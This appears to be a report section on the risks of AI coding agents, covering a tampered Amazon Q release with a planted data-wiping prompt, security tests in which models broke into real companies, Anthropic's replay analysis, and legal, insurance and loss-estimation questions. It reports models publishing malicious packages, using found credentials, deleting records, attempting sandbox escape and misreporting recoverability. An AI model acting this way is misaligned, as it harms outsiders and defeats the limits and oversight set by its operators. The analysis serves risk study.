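The attacker at Cline got in through an agent, but in an earlier case an attacker targeted the agent on each customer's computer. In July 2025, Amazon released version 1.84.0 of Amazon Q Developer, a coding agent that developers can add to the editor VS Code. An outsider had planted instructions in that version to destroy data. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* describes them as data-wiping code.

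AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the incident to a token with too broad a scope in the system that built the extension. The token let the outsider add code to the extension's public repository, and the next release automatically included that code. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), someone who claimed responsibility told 404 Media that they submitted a first change on 13 July and were then given "admin credentials on a silver platter". The tampered version came out on 17 July, and AWS published its bulletin six days later.

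SC Media reports more than 964,000 total installations of the extension. That figure covers every version since the extension first appeared, so it is an upper limit on the number of people at risk, and the true number is probably far lower. AWS's bulletin doesn't give a figure for version 1.84.0.

AWS inspected the planted code and concluded that it had not harmed customers, because a syntax error had kept it from running and changing anything in their environments. AWS has an interest in that conclusion, but other people could examine the code, which was in a public repository and on customers' computers. AWS still told customers to remove the affected version, because the code remained in existing installations.

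Neither company's release process stopped the tampered version. Cline's customers escaped harm because of the payload the attacker chose, and Amazon's because the attacker made a mistake. But a month after the Amazon incident, the s1ngularity attack stole credentials from users of Nx.

### Security tests that reached real companies

An agent can also harm people who have never dealt with the organisation that runs it. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during security tests. Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden text, the "flag". The testing company Irregular built the exercises, and some of its environments were connected to the internet by mistake. OpenAI reported an incident with the same cause.

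Anthropic's four incidents came from seven runs, each with between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work.

| Claude model | What it did to outsiders | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package, then used credentials from one of the systems that installed it to enter a security company's live database | The session timed out while it was preparing another package |
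| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the fictional target's name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | It recognised the company as real in all four runs and carried on |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It realised that the target was real and stopped |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has studied this case less closely |

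Mythos 5 uploaded its package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from, expecting the fictional company to install it. It needed an email address to open an account and took hundreds of actions trying to get one, at one point looking for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. One of those systems exposed its credentials, and the model used them to get into the security company's database.

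An unknown package reached 15 systems, nearly all apparently prepared for malware. The tampered version of Cline, a name developers already trusted, was downloaded about 500 times an hour.

The Opus 4.7 runs probably did more damage. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) called them the most serious in impact because the model had accessed several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic's September assessment adds that the model also deleted records. By July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed an intrusion, so a company can't count on the victim to report an attack by its agent.

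Meta's case is the least documented. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported Meta's admission on 5 August and attributed the incident to a configuration error. Meta told Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved much like other companies' models, and promised a full retrospective.

Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. In one case Gemini guessed passwords until one worked, and in the other two it used credentials it had found in a public repository (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). An agent can thus come across a company's leaked credentials without looking for that company in particular. Google's Heather Adkins said that Gemini stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company (The Straits Times, 2026, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in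 first known breakout by Google’s AI*).

### Why Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models had been told that they had no internet access and had arguably been reasonable to believe it. By September it had changed its mind and faulted the models themselves for biased reasoning (reading evidence in whatever way justified carrying on) and recklessness (continuing with the task even when that could cause harm).

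The case is strongest for Mythos 5. Early on, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", then decided that it was probably in a simulation. To test that belief, Anthropic showed each result from the session, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the results real. The original had clearly recognised about 1% as real, called 72% simulated and not addressed the question for the rest. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the copies were asked directly, but that can't explain the whole gap, since the original called most of the results simulated.

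Anthropic also replayed parts of the session with altered evidence. When Anthropic added signs of a real system at the point where the model was about to commit to the malicious package, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But the share in which it went ahead with actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that it was connected to a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

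In another set of replays, Anthropic added a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. This may exaggerate how quickly an instruction loses its effect in practice, because those turns seem to have come from the original session, which had no reminder. The result is still a reason to state limits immediately before a risky action as well as at the start of a long session.

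The other models behaved better. Opus 4.7 identified its target as real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often in replays that included clues that the attack was unauthorised. The internal model stopped on its own, and in July Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign about newer models. But the model carried on in most later replays, so it may have stopped in the real session by luck.

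Google disagrees about its own incidents, saying that they caused no damage and that it didn't consider Gemini's behaviour misaligned, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). The two judgements are compatible if Gemini stopped as soon as it recognised a real company. But Google hasn't published replays like Anthropic's, and the same claim about Anthropic's internal model looked weaker after testing.

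Irregular also doubts that the behaviour was unusual. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the fictional company's name matched a real web domain through an oversight, and that models considered attacking the domain in a small fraction of cases. CTech reports that the models had internal addresses for the simulated target and mostly kept to them, and that the real site was poorly protected. This is good evidence that the behaviour was rare, but a company running agents at scale may repeat an exercise thousands of times, and one bad run is enough to harm an outsider.

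Anthropic's evidence supports a fairly narrow accusation against Mythos 5. Anthropic found no evidence that the model had a goal beyond the assigned exercise, and its tools for reading the model's internal activity gave only weak signs that the model's statements didn't match its internal state.

### How the tests differ from ordinary coding work

In these tests, as in the UK AI Security Institute's exercises, the models' task was to attack, unlike in ordinary coding work. They also ran without the safeguards against hacking that come with released models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that such exercises push models to persist and find creative ways round obstacles, and that a model is more likely to look elsewhere when the target is offline or the task can't be done.

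The instructions were also unusual. All four of Anthropic's prompts told the model that it had no internet access, but none forbade it to use the internet or listed the systems it could attack. Telling a model "You do not have internet access" gives it no rule to follow if the statement turns out to be false. Anthropic now wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead.

For these reasons Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Its safeguards against hacking would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely. Claude Code's auto mode, which automatically reviews an agent's actions, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's, perhaps because that session looked so much like a normal exercise.

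Anthropic also tested whether the recklessness appears in other kinds of work. It simulated software engineering, data engineering and server administration tasks that a model couldn't complete without testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox. It separately simulated a capture-the-flag exercise resembling the real incidents.

| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox in the coding tasks |
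|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The eight models rank very differently in the two columns. The rank correlation is exactly zero, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. Mythos 5.1 was third worst in the hacking exercise but never tried to leave its sandbox in the coding tasks. With only eight models, this could be chance, and Anthropic warns against relying on the exact order. Still, the difference is a reason not to choose a coding agent by how it behaved in a hacking test.

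These rates are too high to use as estimates for everyday work, because the coding tasks were impossible to finish within the limits and, in the hacking exercise, another AI was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. Models also took severely harmful actions only when they thought that at least part of the situation was fake, and in these simulations they were right. Still, the coding column shows that models can push past their limits without being asked to hack anything. It also shows a large improvement between the models of early 2026 and Mythos 5.1.

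### Who was directing the agent

A customer whose disk is wiped suffers the same loss whoever caused it. But the organisation that ran the agent needs to know the cause, to prevent a repeat and because it may affect the organisation's liability. There are three possible causes.

**An outsider uses the agent's access.** Cline had given its sorting agent a harmless job, but the agent was dangerous because strangers could write to it. In the Amazon case, the outsider got in through a build token and planted instructions for agents belonging to Amazon's customers. If the instructions had run, a customer investigating the damage would have found that their own agent caused it, using their own credentials.

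**The agent acts beyond its task.** In the security tests, users asked the models to attack a fictional company, and the models extended the attack to real ones without anyone hijacking them. Opus 4.7 is a borderline case because it mistook the real company for its assigned target and nobody had told it which systems were off limits.

**An authorised user directs the agent to do harm.** In November 2025, Anthropic said it had stopped the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI, in which the attackers used Claude (Smith, 2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further hacking, fraud and surveillance operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

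SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an intruder who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and built a group of agents there from an AI coding chatbot. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. They were following their own operator's instructions, but that operator had no right to be in the systems where they ran.

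A more obedient model would overreach less, but it would be more dangerous if a malicious user controlled it. Such a user can be stopped only if the model refuses, the provider notices, or the credentials don't permit the action. The published cases mostly involve criminals, but an employee could misuse a company's agent in the same way. An agent that runs under the employee's own account gives them speed and skill but no new access. If the agent has a broader account shared by the whole team, everyone who can give it a task can also use that account, including any release credentials it holds.

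## Damage to the organisation's reputation, legal position and finances

A coding agent can delete a database in seconds, but most of the cost to the organisation comes afterwards, in repair work, lost business, legal duties and claims. The PocketOS incident shows these costs unusually clearly because the company's founder described them while they were still growing.

### What the deletion cost PocketOS and its customers

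PocketOS's customers are mostly small car-rental firms, some of which had used the software for five years. Crane wrote that on the morning after the deletion, people were arriving to collect cars and the firms had no record of who they were. The payment company Stripe was also still charging the newest customers, whose accounts were missing from the restored database. Crane expected that mismatch to take weeks to clear up. Recovering the full data must have saved PocketOS much of this work, though staff presumably then had to combine the recovered records with bookings made over the weekend.

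The rental firms were PocketOS's customers and had not chosen the agent or the hosting company, so they would naturally seek compensation from PocketOS, whichever supplier was at fault. PocketOS would have to pay any refund or settlement unless it could recover the money from a supplier or an insurer. Crane gave no figure for the losses.

A leak is costly even if the service never stops, because the organisation has to find out who could see the data, replace credentials, and perhaps notify thousands of people.

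### Whom people blamed for PocketOS

Crane blamed Railway most. He called its failures "arguably worse than Cursor's" because they were part of its design and affected every customer with live data on Railway. He criticised Cursor for advertising guardrails against destructive commands when its own agent had run one. He left Anthropic's responsibility for the model to a later post. He said little about PocketOS's own part, except that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do.

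Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that the post had more than 6.8 million views within days. Many readers blamed Crane. One commenter at Tom's Hardware asked why anyone would give an agent permission to delete a volume. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributed the outage partly to a decision to give an agent access to production code, although by Crane's account the agent was working in staging and reached production on its own. The AI Incident Database lists both PocketOS and Crane personally as the "deployer", so anyone who looks up either name there will find the incident.

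Some of the blame went to the wrong company. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) described Cursor as operated by Anthropic, and Leib called it Railway's code editor, but Cursor's maker was a separate company from both.

Railway admitted more than it had to when Abdelwahab conceded that its process for creating tokens had steered the customer towards one that was too broad. But Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, also told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" had caused the deletion, which implies that the customer was responsible for the agent.

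Replit's position was simpler, because it had supplied both the agent and the database.

| Company | Role | What it conceded | What it changed or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway | Hosted PocketOS's data and issued the token | The token was too easy to make too broad, and deletion through the API was immediate | A 48-hour delay on such deletions, and a review of how customers choose a token's scope |
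| Cursor | Supplied PocketOS's agent | Tom's Hardware had seen no statement when the data came back | Nothing that Tom's Hardware had seen |
| Anthropic | Supplied the model | Tom's Hardware had seen no statement when the data came back | Nothing that Tom's Hardware had seen |
| Replit | Supplied the agent and hosted the database in the 2025 case | The deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" | A refund, an investigation, separate test and live databases, easier restoring, and a planning-only mode |

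Crane's tone changed as soon as the data came back. On Saturday he had complained that Railway's chief executive had not called him, but by Monday he was praising Cooper for stepping in fast and getting the data restored within 30 minutes. Cooper confirmed that time, counting from his contact with Crane. If that is right, the recovery was quick, and Railway's support process caused most of the long wait. Railway's Sarah Bedell said that a support engineer had believed a colleague was already handling the request, as Chandler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. Much of the public criticism of Railway therefore resulted from an ordinary administrative error.

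In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another Railway customer asked whether the company could recover a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied, quoting the documentation, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Yet Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps off-site disaster backups for every customer. The two volumes may have differed in some way that affected recovery, or Railway may have helped this customer later. Otherwise, PocketOS most likely got its data back because millions of people were watching. A less prominent company should not count on the same help.

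Chandler contrasts Crane with another founder, Alexey Grigorev of DataTalks.Club. Grigorev blamed himself rather than a supplier, writing that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". His remedies were extra backups, daily restore tests and protection against deletion, all of which he could put in place himself.

### The reaction to Replit

Jason Lemkin was angriest while he still believed the Replit agent's claim that the data was unrecoverable. He said he would "never trust @Replit again", according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded publicly within days and offered a refund and an investigation, NDTV reported.

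Soon afterwards Lemkin told Fortune that Replit had taken "good, important steps on a journey", though he thought such tools were not yet ready for many commercial uses. He also said he should have challenged the agent's claim about the data. The customer got some of the blame here too. The Stack, a technology news site, presented the story as a "vibe coding" chief executive deleting a production database.

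Both customers became less critical once they had their data back and someone senior had responded. Two cases are too few to tell which mattered more. Both founders also had a large audience that the supplier wanted to win over.

### Is there evidence of lasting commercial harm?

Replit's sales figures show no damage from the deletion. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $100 million in June 2025, the month before the deletion, and $150 million by September (Bort, 2025, *Replit hits $3B valuation on $150 million annualized revenue*). An investment researcher estimated it at $300 million by the end of 2025 and $525 million in April 2026 (Asplund, 2026, *Replit passes $500M/year*). In March 2026 investors valued the company at $9 billion, three times its previous valuation (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Vibe coding startup Replit closes $400M round at $9B valuation*).

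These figures show that Replit's business didn't collapse, but the incident may still have reduced its sales. Demand for AI coding tools was growing so quickly that Replit could have lost thousands of cautious customers and still tripled its revenue. Measuring the effect would require knowing how fast Replit would have grown without the incident, or at least how many customers left in the weeks after it. Replit was also the agent's supplier, so its sales are weak evidence of what happens to an organisation whose own agent deletes its customers' data.

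PocketOS is that kind of organisation, but it has published no revenue or customer numbers from before and after the incident. The OECD record lists reputational harm among the effects but gives no figure for it. Crane told Leib that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would keep using it every day.

Almost all academic research on the effects of data breaches concerns large companies. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) examined 188 successful attacks on US listed companies between 2005 and 2017. When attackers took customers' financial information, the company's share price fell by roughly 1% relative to the market over the three days around the news. The loss in market value was much larger than the direct costs of the attack, which suggests that investors expected customers to leave or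 further weaknesses to emerge. Sales growth also slowed at large firms and retailers. Attacks that took no such information had little measurable effect.

In *Do data breaches damage reputation? Evidence from 45 companies between 2002 and 2018*, Makridis (2021) measured reputation using scores derived from surveys of how people regard brands. The largest and most prominent breaches were associated with a 5–9% fall in the value of a company's reputation. Across breaches in general, scores did not fall and if anything rose afterwards. A breach is unlikely to improve a reputation, so the rise probably reflects something else, such as well-known and growing companies being more attractive targets. This, along with the small and non-random sample of companies, is a reason to treat the 5–9% figure cautiously too.

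On this evidence, a moderate leak at a large company usually does little lasting damage to its reputation, but theft of customers' financial details does more. Neither study covers an agent that deletes data by accident.

The results may not apply well to a start-up. A large retailer has millions of customers who each make small decisions, while a young software company may depend on a few contracts. If the dentists' software firm from the earlier example sells to 400 practices, and one dental chain owns 80 of them, the firm could lose a fifth of its customers in a single cancellation. A listed company can also absorb a bad quarter that would use up a start-up's cash. Many customers of a big bank stay because moving is a nuisance, whereas a start-up is often trying to win new customers, who can choose a rival. On the other hand, most start-ups are so little known that only their customers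 hear about an incident unless the founder publishes it.

### Duties to report an incident

The law may require an organisation to report an incident it would rather keep quiet. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers deletions as well as leaks. It defines a personal-data breach as a security failure that leads, even by accident, to personal data being destroyed, lost, altered, or disclosed or accessed without authorisation.

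| Who must report | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation that decides how the data is used (the "controller") | The data-protection regulator | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| The controller | The people affected | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
| A company handling the data for a controller (a "processor") | The controller | Without undue delay |
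| A company with shares listed in the US | Investors, in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material |

Suppose the dentists' software firm serves practices in the EU, and its agent deletes a day of appointments. Each practice is a controller and the firm is its processor. The firm has to tell every practice promptly, and each practice must judge the risk to its own patients. If the firm restores everything by lunchtime, the risk may be low enough that no practice has to notify the regulator. If the agent instead publishes the patients' names and treatments, the practices will almost certainly have to notify both the regulator and the patients.

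The 72 hours start only when the controller becomes aware of the breach. In the PixelLeak cases, billing records were online before a security company told the organisation. An organisation in that position has three days to find out what an agent published and whom it concerns, which is hard without session records. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to regulators only when the risk is high. The 72-hour rule applies until such a change takes effect.

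Most US states require notice when somebody obtains certain kinds of personal information without authority, so a deletion alone would usually not trigger the requirement.

For listed companies, an incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The SEC's 2023 rule requires companies to make that judgement without unreasonable delay. The SEC said when it adopted the rule that an accident can count as a cybersecurity incident even without an attacker. Amazon's 13-hour interruption to one service in one region would be far too small to matter to its investors, but the same interruption to a small listed company's only product might be material. Banking associations asked the SEC in 2025 to withdraw the rule, so a company should check whether it has changed.

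These duties depend on what happened to data, systems or investors, and an agent's involvement alone doesn't trigger them. Even California's law on the most advanced AI models did not require OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

### When leaked code stops being a secret

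Companies often protect source code and product plans as trade secrets. This protection needs no registration, but it lasts only while the information stays secret. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because other people don't generally know it and can't easily discover it. The EU's 2016 trade-secrets directive has a similar test.

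If an agent publishes code, the company can therefore lose its right to stop a competitor from using what the code reveals. The company is more likely to keep that right if it removes the code quickly. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court accepted that publishing a secret online does not necessarily destroy it if the publication is so obscure or brief that the relevant people don't learn the secret. A file that was public for ten minutes may still be protected, while screenshots of an unreleased product that stayed up for months are much harder to defend as secret. Copyright in the code doesn't depend on secrecy, but it covers only the code as written, so a competitor could still copy the ideas.

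Broad access can weaken the company's legal position even before the agent leaks anything. In a lawsuit over stolen code, the other side could argue that the company failed to take reasonable measures to protect it, because the agent could publish anything, ran without a sandbox and used a developer's personal subscription. It is uncertain how far that argument would succeed, since the legal test doesn't require perfect security. Sending code to a model provider under a confidentiality contract is much easier to justify, since companies have long shared secrets with contractors on the same basis.

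### Contracts and insurance

How much an organisation can recover from a supplier for the damage usually depends first on the supplier's standard terms. Software and cloud contracts commonly exclude lost profits and cap other claims at what the customer paid over some period, often a year. A company that spends $200 a month on a coding agent might then recover at most $2,400, however large its losses. Terms differ, and a court may refuse to enforce a limit in some circumstances, such as after deliberate wrongdoing. A start-up paying by credit card cannot negotiate a higher cap, though large customers sometimes can.

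Insurance may not cover the loss. Salangsang (2026) notes in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* that cyber policies typically cover harm from an intruder. If the company's own agent deletes records with a valid credential, there is no intruder and possibly no insured event. A compromised agent would fit the usual wording better, since an outsider is directing it. Whether the insurer pays could therefore depend on the cause of the deletion, and the company may need the agent's session record to prove that cause.

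Salangsang, who co-founded the firm Truscott, says insurers are moving in opposite directions on AI. In January 2026, the body that drafts much of the standard policy wording in the US released its first clauses excluding generative AI from general liability policies. Some large insurers have also sought approval to stop covering any claim arising from AI under policies for directors and professional mistakes. Leading cyber insurers, however, now add clauses confirming that they cover security failures caused by AI, but often with a much lower limit. In Salangsang's example, a company with $5 million of cover might have only $500,000 for an AI claim, so it would have to pay $1.5 million of a $2 million loss itself.

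Some insurers also exclude failures that affect many customers at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error. A fault in a widely used coding agent could lead to linked claims of this kind.

The article is an opinion piece and doesn't quote a policy, so it is more useful for finding questions to ask a broker than for establishing what a particular policy covers. It also repeats that PocketOS lost its backups, four months after the recovery. Salangsang's most useful question is whether the policy would still pay if the company's own AI caused a loss without an attacker.

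### Lawsuits and regulators in 2026

The first lawsuits over rogue agents concern AI developers and mostly involve attacks on outsiders. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. LASST alleges that about 700 agents took part during hacking tests run without OpenAI's usual cyber safeguards (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). It is seeking a court order to prevent further unauthorised access, not damages. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

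In November, four non-profits filed a broader case in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists further allegations, including access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Like the non-profits' earlier case, this one seeks an order rather than compensation, so neither will show what an organisation would have to pay a company that its agent has harmed. Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to sue OpenAI, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

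LASST's complaint cites AB 316, a California law that may matter more to ordinary users of coding agents than the lawsuit itself. The law stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. An organisation sued in California because its agent wiped a customer's data could not use that defence, but it could still argue that it took reasonable care or that somebody else caused the loss.

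The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has taken a similar position. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that if a person tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. In *A view from DC*, an opinion piece for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan interprets this to mean that companies will be held responsible for what their agents do. The piece also reports that the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR. Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need logs showing who authorised a task and what limits applied.

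Until then, the FTC had mostly pursued false advertising about AI. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the agency acts on concrete misstatements about what a product can do but does not want to restrict tools merely because somebody could misuse them. A supplier that advertises guardrails it doesn't have is therefore at more risk than one that promises little. The same applies to an organisation that tells its customers an agent cannot touch their data.

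The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a hacking law, applies to people who access a computer intentionally. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that such laws are poorly equipped for agents. A company whose agent accesses somebody else's system may not have intended the access, so the victim may have to sue for negligence instead.

Two lawsuits from outside coding suggest how claims might develop, although a filed complaint doesn't show that its argument would succeed. After hackers stole user data in November 2025, a customer sued both OpenAI and Mixpanel, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025). Customers of a company whose agent leaks their data could likewise sue both the company and its supplier, leaving a court to divide the blame. In July 2026 a business owner sued OpenAI for allegedly misrepresenting how reliable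 ChatGPT's legal advice was, according to Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026). A company in PocketOS's position could make a similar claim about advertised guardrails.

### Who should answer for the damage?

The organisation that runs the agent chose to use it, decided where it would run, and knows which data it can't do without. It can keep a backup elsewhere without anyone's permission. If it could pass every loss to a supplier, it would have less reason to take such precautions. But an organisation can only guard against dangers it knows about, and Crane did not know what the Railway token could do. He also relied on safeguards that Cursor advertised, and a small company has no practical way to test such claims.

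There are good reasons for the supplier of an agent to bear part of the loss when the agent ignores an explicit limit. The supplier chooses the default settings, sees reports of accidents from many organisations, can protect every customer with one improvement, and earns more when customers give the agent more freedom. But it doesn't decide which credentials are left on a customer's laptop, and it can't tell whether a volume holds test data or a company's only records. Responsibility is also hard to divide when one company makes the model and another builds the agent around it, as in the PocketOS case.

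If responsibility should fall on whoever could have prevented the loss most easily, Railway bears a large share of it for PocketOS's loss. Within days, Railway extended its delay on deletions to its API. The delay works whether the request comes from a confused agent, a thief or a tired employee, and adding it was easier than making every model reliable or teaching every customer about token scopes. Railway could say that it did what its documentation promised, because the request carried a genuine token and customers' automatic scripts relied on the API to carry out instructions immediately.

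That argument is weaker for leaks, because a host can delay a deletion for 48 hours but can't recall data that strangers have already copied. It also doesn't apply to the DataTalks.Club deletion, where the user had turned off the permission checks and approved the destructive command himself.

In practice, the organisation running the agent usually pays first. Its customers complain to it, it has to meet any reporting duties, and it must keep trading while it argues with suppliers and insurers. Until courts have decided some of these cases, an organisation should give an agent only access whose misuse it could afford to pay for on its own.

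## Estimating likelihood and loss

To judge whether it could afford an agent's mistakes, an organisation needs to estimate how often each kind of harm will happen and what it will cost. Researchers have measured some of the rates, such as secrets leaked per commit. Nobody has measured others, such as how often agents delete production databases. Expected loss puts both on one scale:

expected loss per year = uses per year × probability of harm per use × cost of each event

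A "use" can be a commit, a session or a single command. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) bases the price of insurance for AI agents on the same calculation. The calculation also works for single actions. *CASEL* (2026) tested ways to choose which of an agent's actions could go ahead without a person's approval. Ranking them by probability times cost roughly halved the average loss compared with ranking by uncertainty alone.

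### One firm's risks

Suppose the dentists' software firm has grown and has $1 million in cash. Its agents now make 400 commits a week and run 100,000 sessions a year, many of which end without a commit. GitGuardian found 13 to 31 secrets per 1,000 Claude Code commits on public GitHub in late 2025. At those rates, the firm should expect about 5 to 12 leaked secrets a week before scanning, or 270 to 645 a year.

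The costs in this table are invented, and so are the rates for deletions and tampered releases.

| Harm | How often | Cost of each | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret in a commit, replaced before anyone misuses it | 270 to 645 times a year | $200 | $54,000 to $129,000 |
| Production data deleted, then recovered | Once in 50 years to once in 2 years | $150,000 | $3,000 to $75,000 |
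| Tampered release reaches the 400 practices | Once in 1,000 years to once in 50 years | $5 million | $5,000 to $100,000 |

The ranges overlap, so the ranking of the harms is still undecided. To narrow it down, the firm can work out how often an unmeasured harm would have to happen to cost as much as the measured one. Leaked secrets cost at least $54,000 a year. Deletions would match that figure if they happened about once every three years, and tampered releases if they happened once every 93 years. Staff who can't estimate the probability of a tampered release may still be able to judge whether one is likely to happen more often than that. If every developer's laptop holds the release token, it probably is, and tampered releases belong above leaked secrets in the ranking.

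### Losses the firm would not survive

Expected loss is an average over many years, and a firm gets that average only if it stays in business. A guaranteed bill of $54,000 every year has the same expected loss as a 1% annual chance of losing $5.4 million. But a $5.4 million loss would bankrupt the firm, even though it can budget for $54,000 a year.

The firm also can't pay out more than it has. If a tampered release does $5 million of damage, the firm loses its $1 million and the dental practices bear most of the rest. If the firm counted only its own losses, it would count only about a fifth of the damage.

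It therefore makes sense to identify every loss larger than the firm's cash and reliable insurance could cover, and to decide separately whether to grant the access that could cause it, even if the expected loss is small. Only the remaining risks need ranking. Trout and colleagues likewise set a separate price for losses that hit many policyholders at once, because over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. The firm has a smaller version of this problem, since a faulty agent update would reach all its developers in the same week.

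The cost of an incident is often easier to estimate than its frequency. A deleted database costs much the same whether an agent or an administrator deleted it, so older accidents caused by people are a reasonable guide to cost. To estimate the worst case, Trout and colleagues recommend red teaming, in which testers attack the organisation's own system to find out how much damage they can make it do.

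### Public rates and private code

The estimate of 5 to 12 secrets a week is based on public code, but the firm's code is private. GitGuardian found that internal repositories were about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets, and thinks developers are less careful when they don't expect outsiders to see their code. A private commit isn't necessarily six times as risky, though, because a company repository may hold ten years of commits. The public rate also understates how many secrets would get through without scanning, because GitHub's push protection blocked some before GitGuardian could count them.

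Other differences may make the estimate too high. The commits came from 2025 models, and some of the detected secrets were probably inactive. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) calls an earlier edition of GitGuardian's figures a vendor measurement rather than a census, and notes that detecting a credential does not establish that it worked. Far fewer people can also see a secret in a private repository, so a leak there usually causes less loss.

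The firm can replace this estimate with its own fairly soon. Measuring a rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 events, according to a formula that *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock) applied to self-driving cars. At 5 to 12 secrets a week, the firm would have 96 in roughly 8 to 18 weeks. If it deleted production data once every five years, it would need 480 years to measure that rate as precisely.

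### What a clean record proves

For rare harms, most firms have only a clean record to go on. Suppose the dentists' firm has logged 3,000 sessions without an unwanted destructive act. If the probability of such an act in each session is *p*, the probability of *n* clean sessions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* that would produce so clean a record only 5% of the time:

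(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 3,000 sessions, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1% per session. At 100,000 sessions a year, that would mean up to about 100 destructive acts.

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons and credited it to the statistician Hanley. Eypasch collected published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major blood-vessel injury. The upper bounds on that risk still ranged from 4 to 120 in 1,000 operations.

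The figure of 100 acts a year is a limit, not a forecast. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 sessions can't show that:

| True rate per session | Chance of 3,000 clean sessions | Destructive acts expected in 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 10 |
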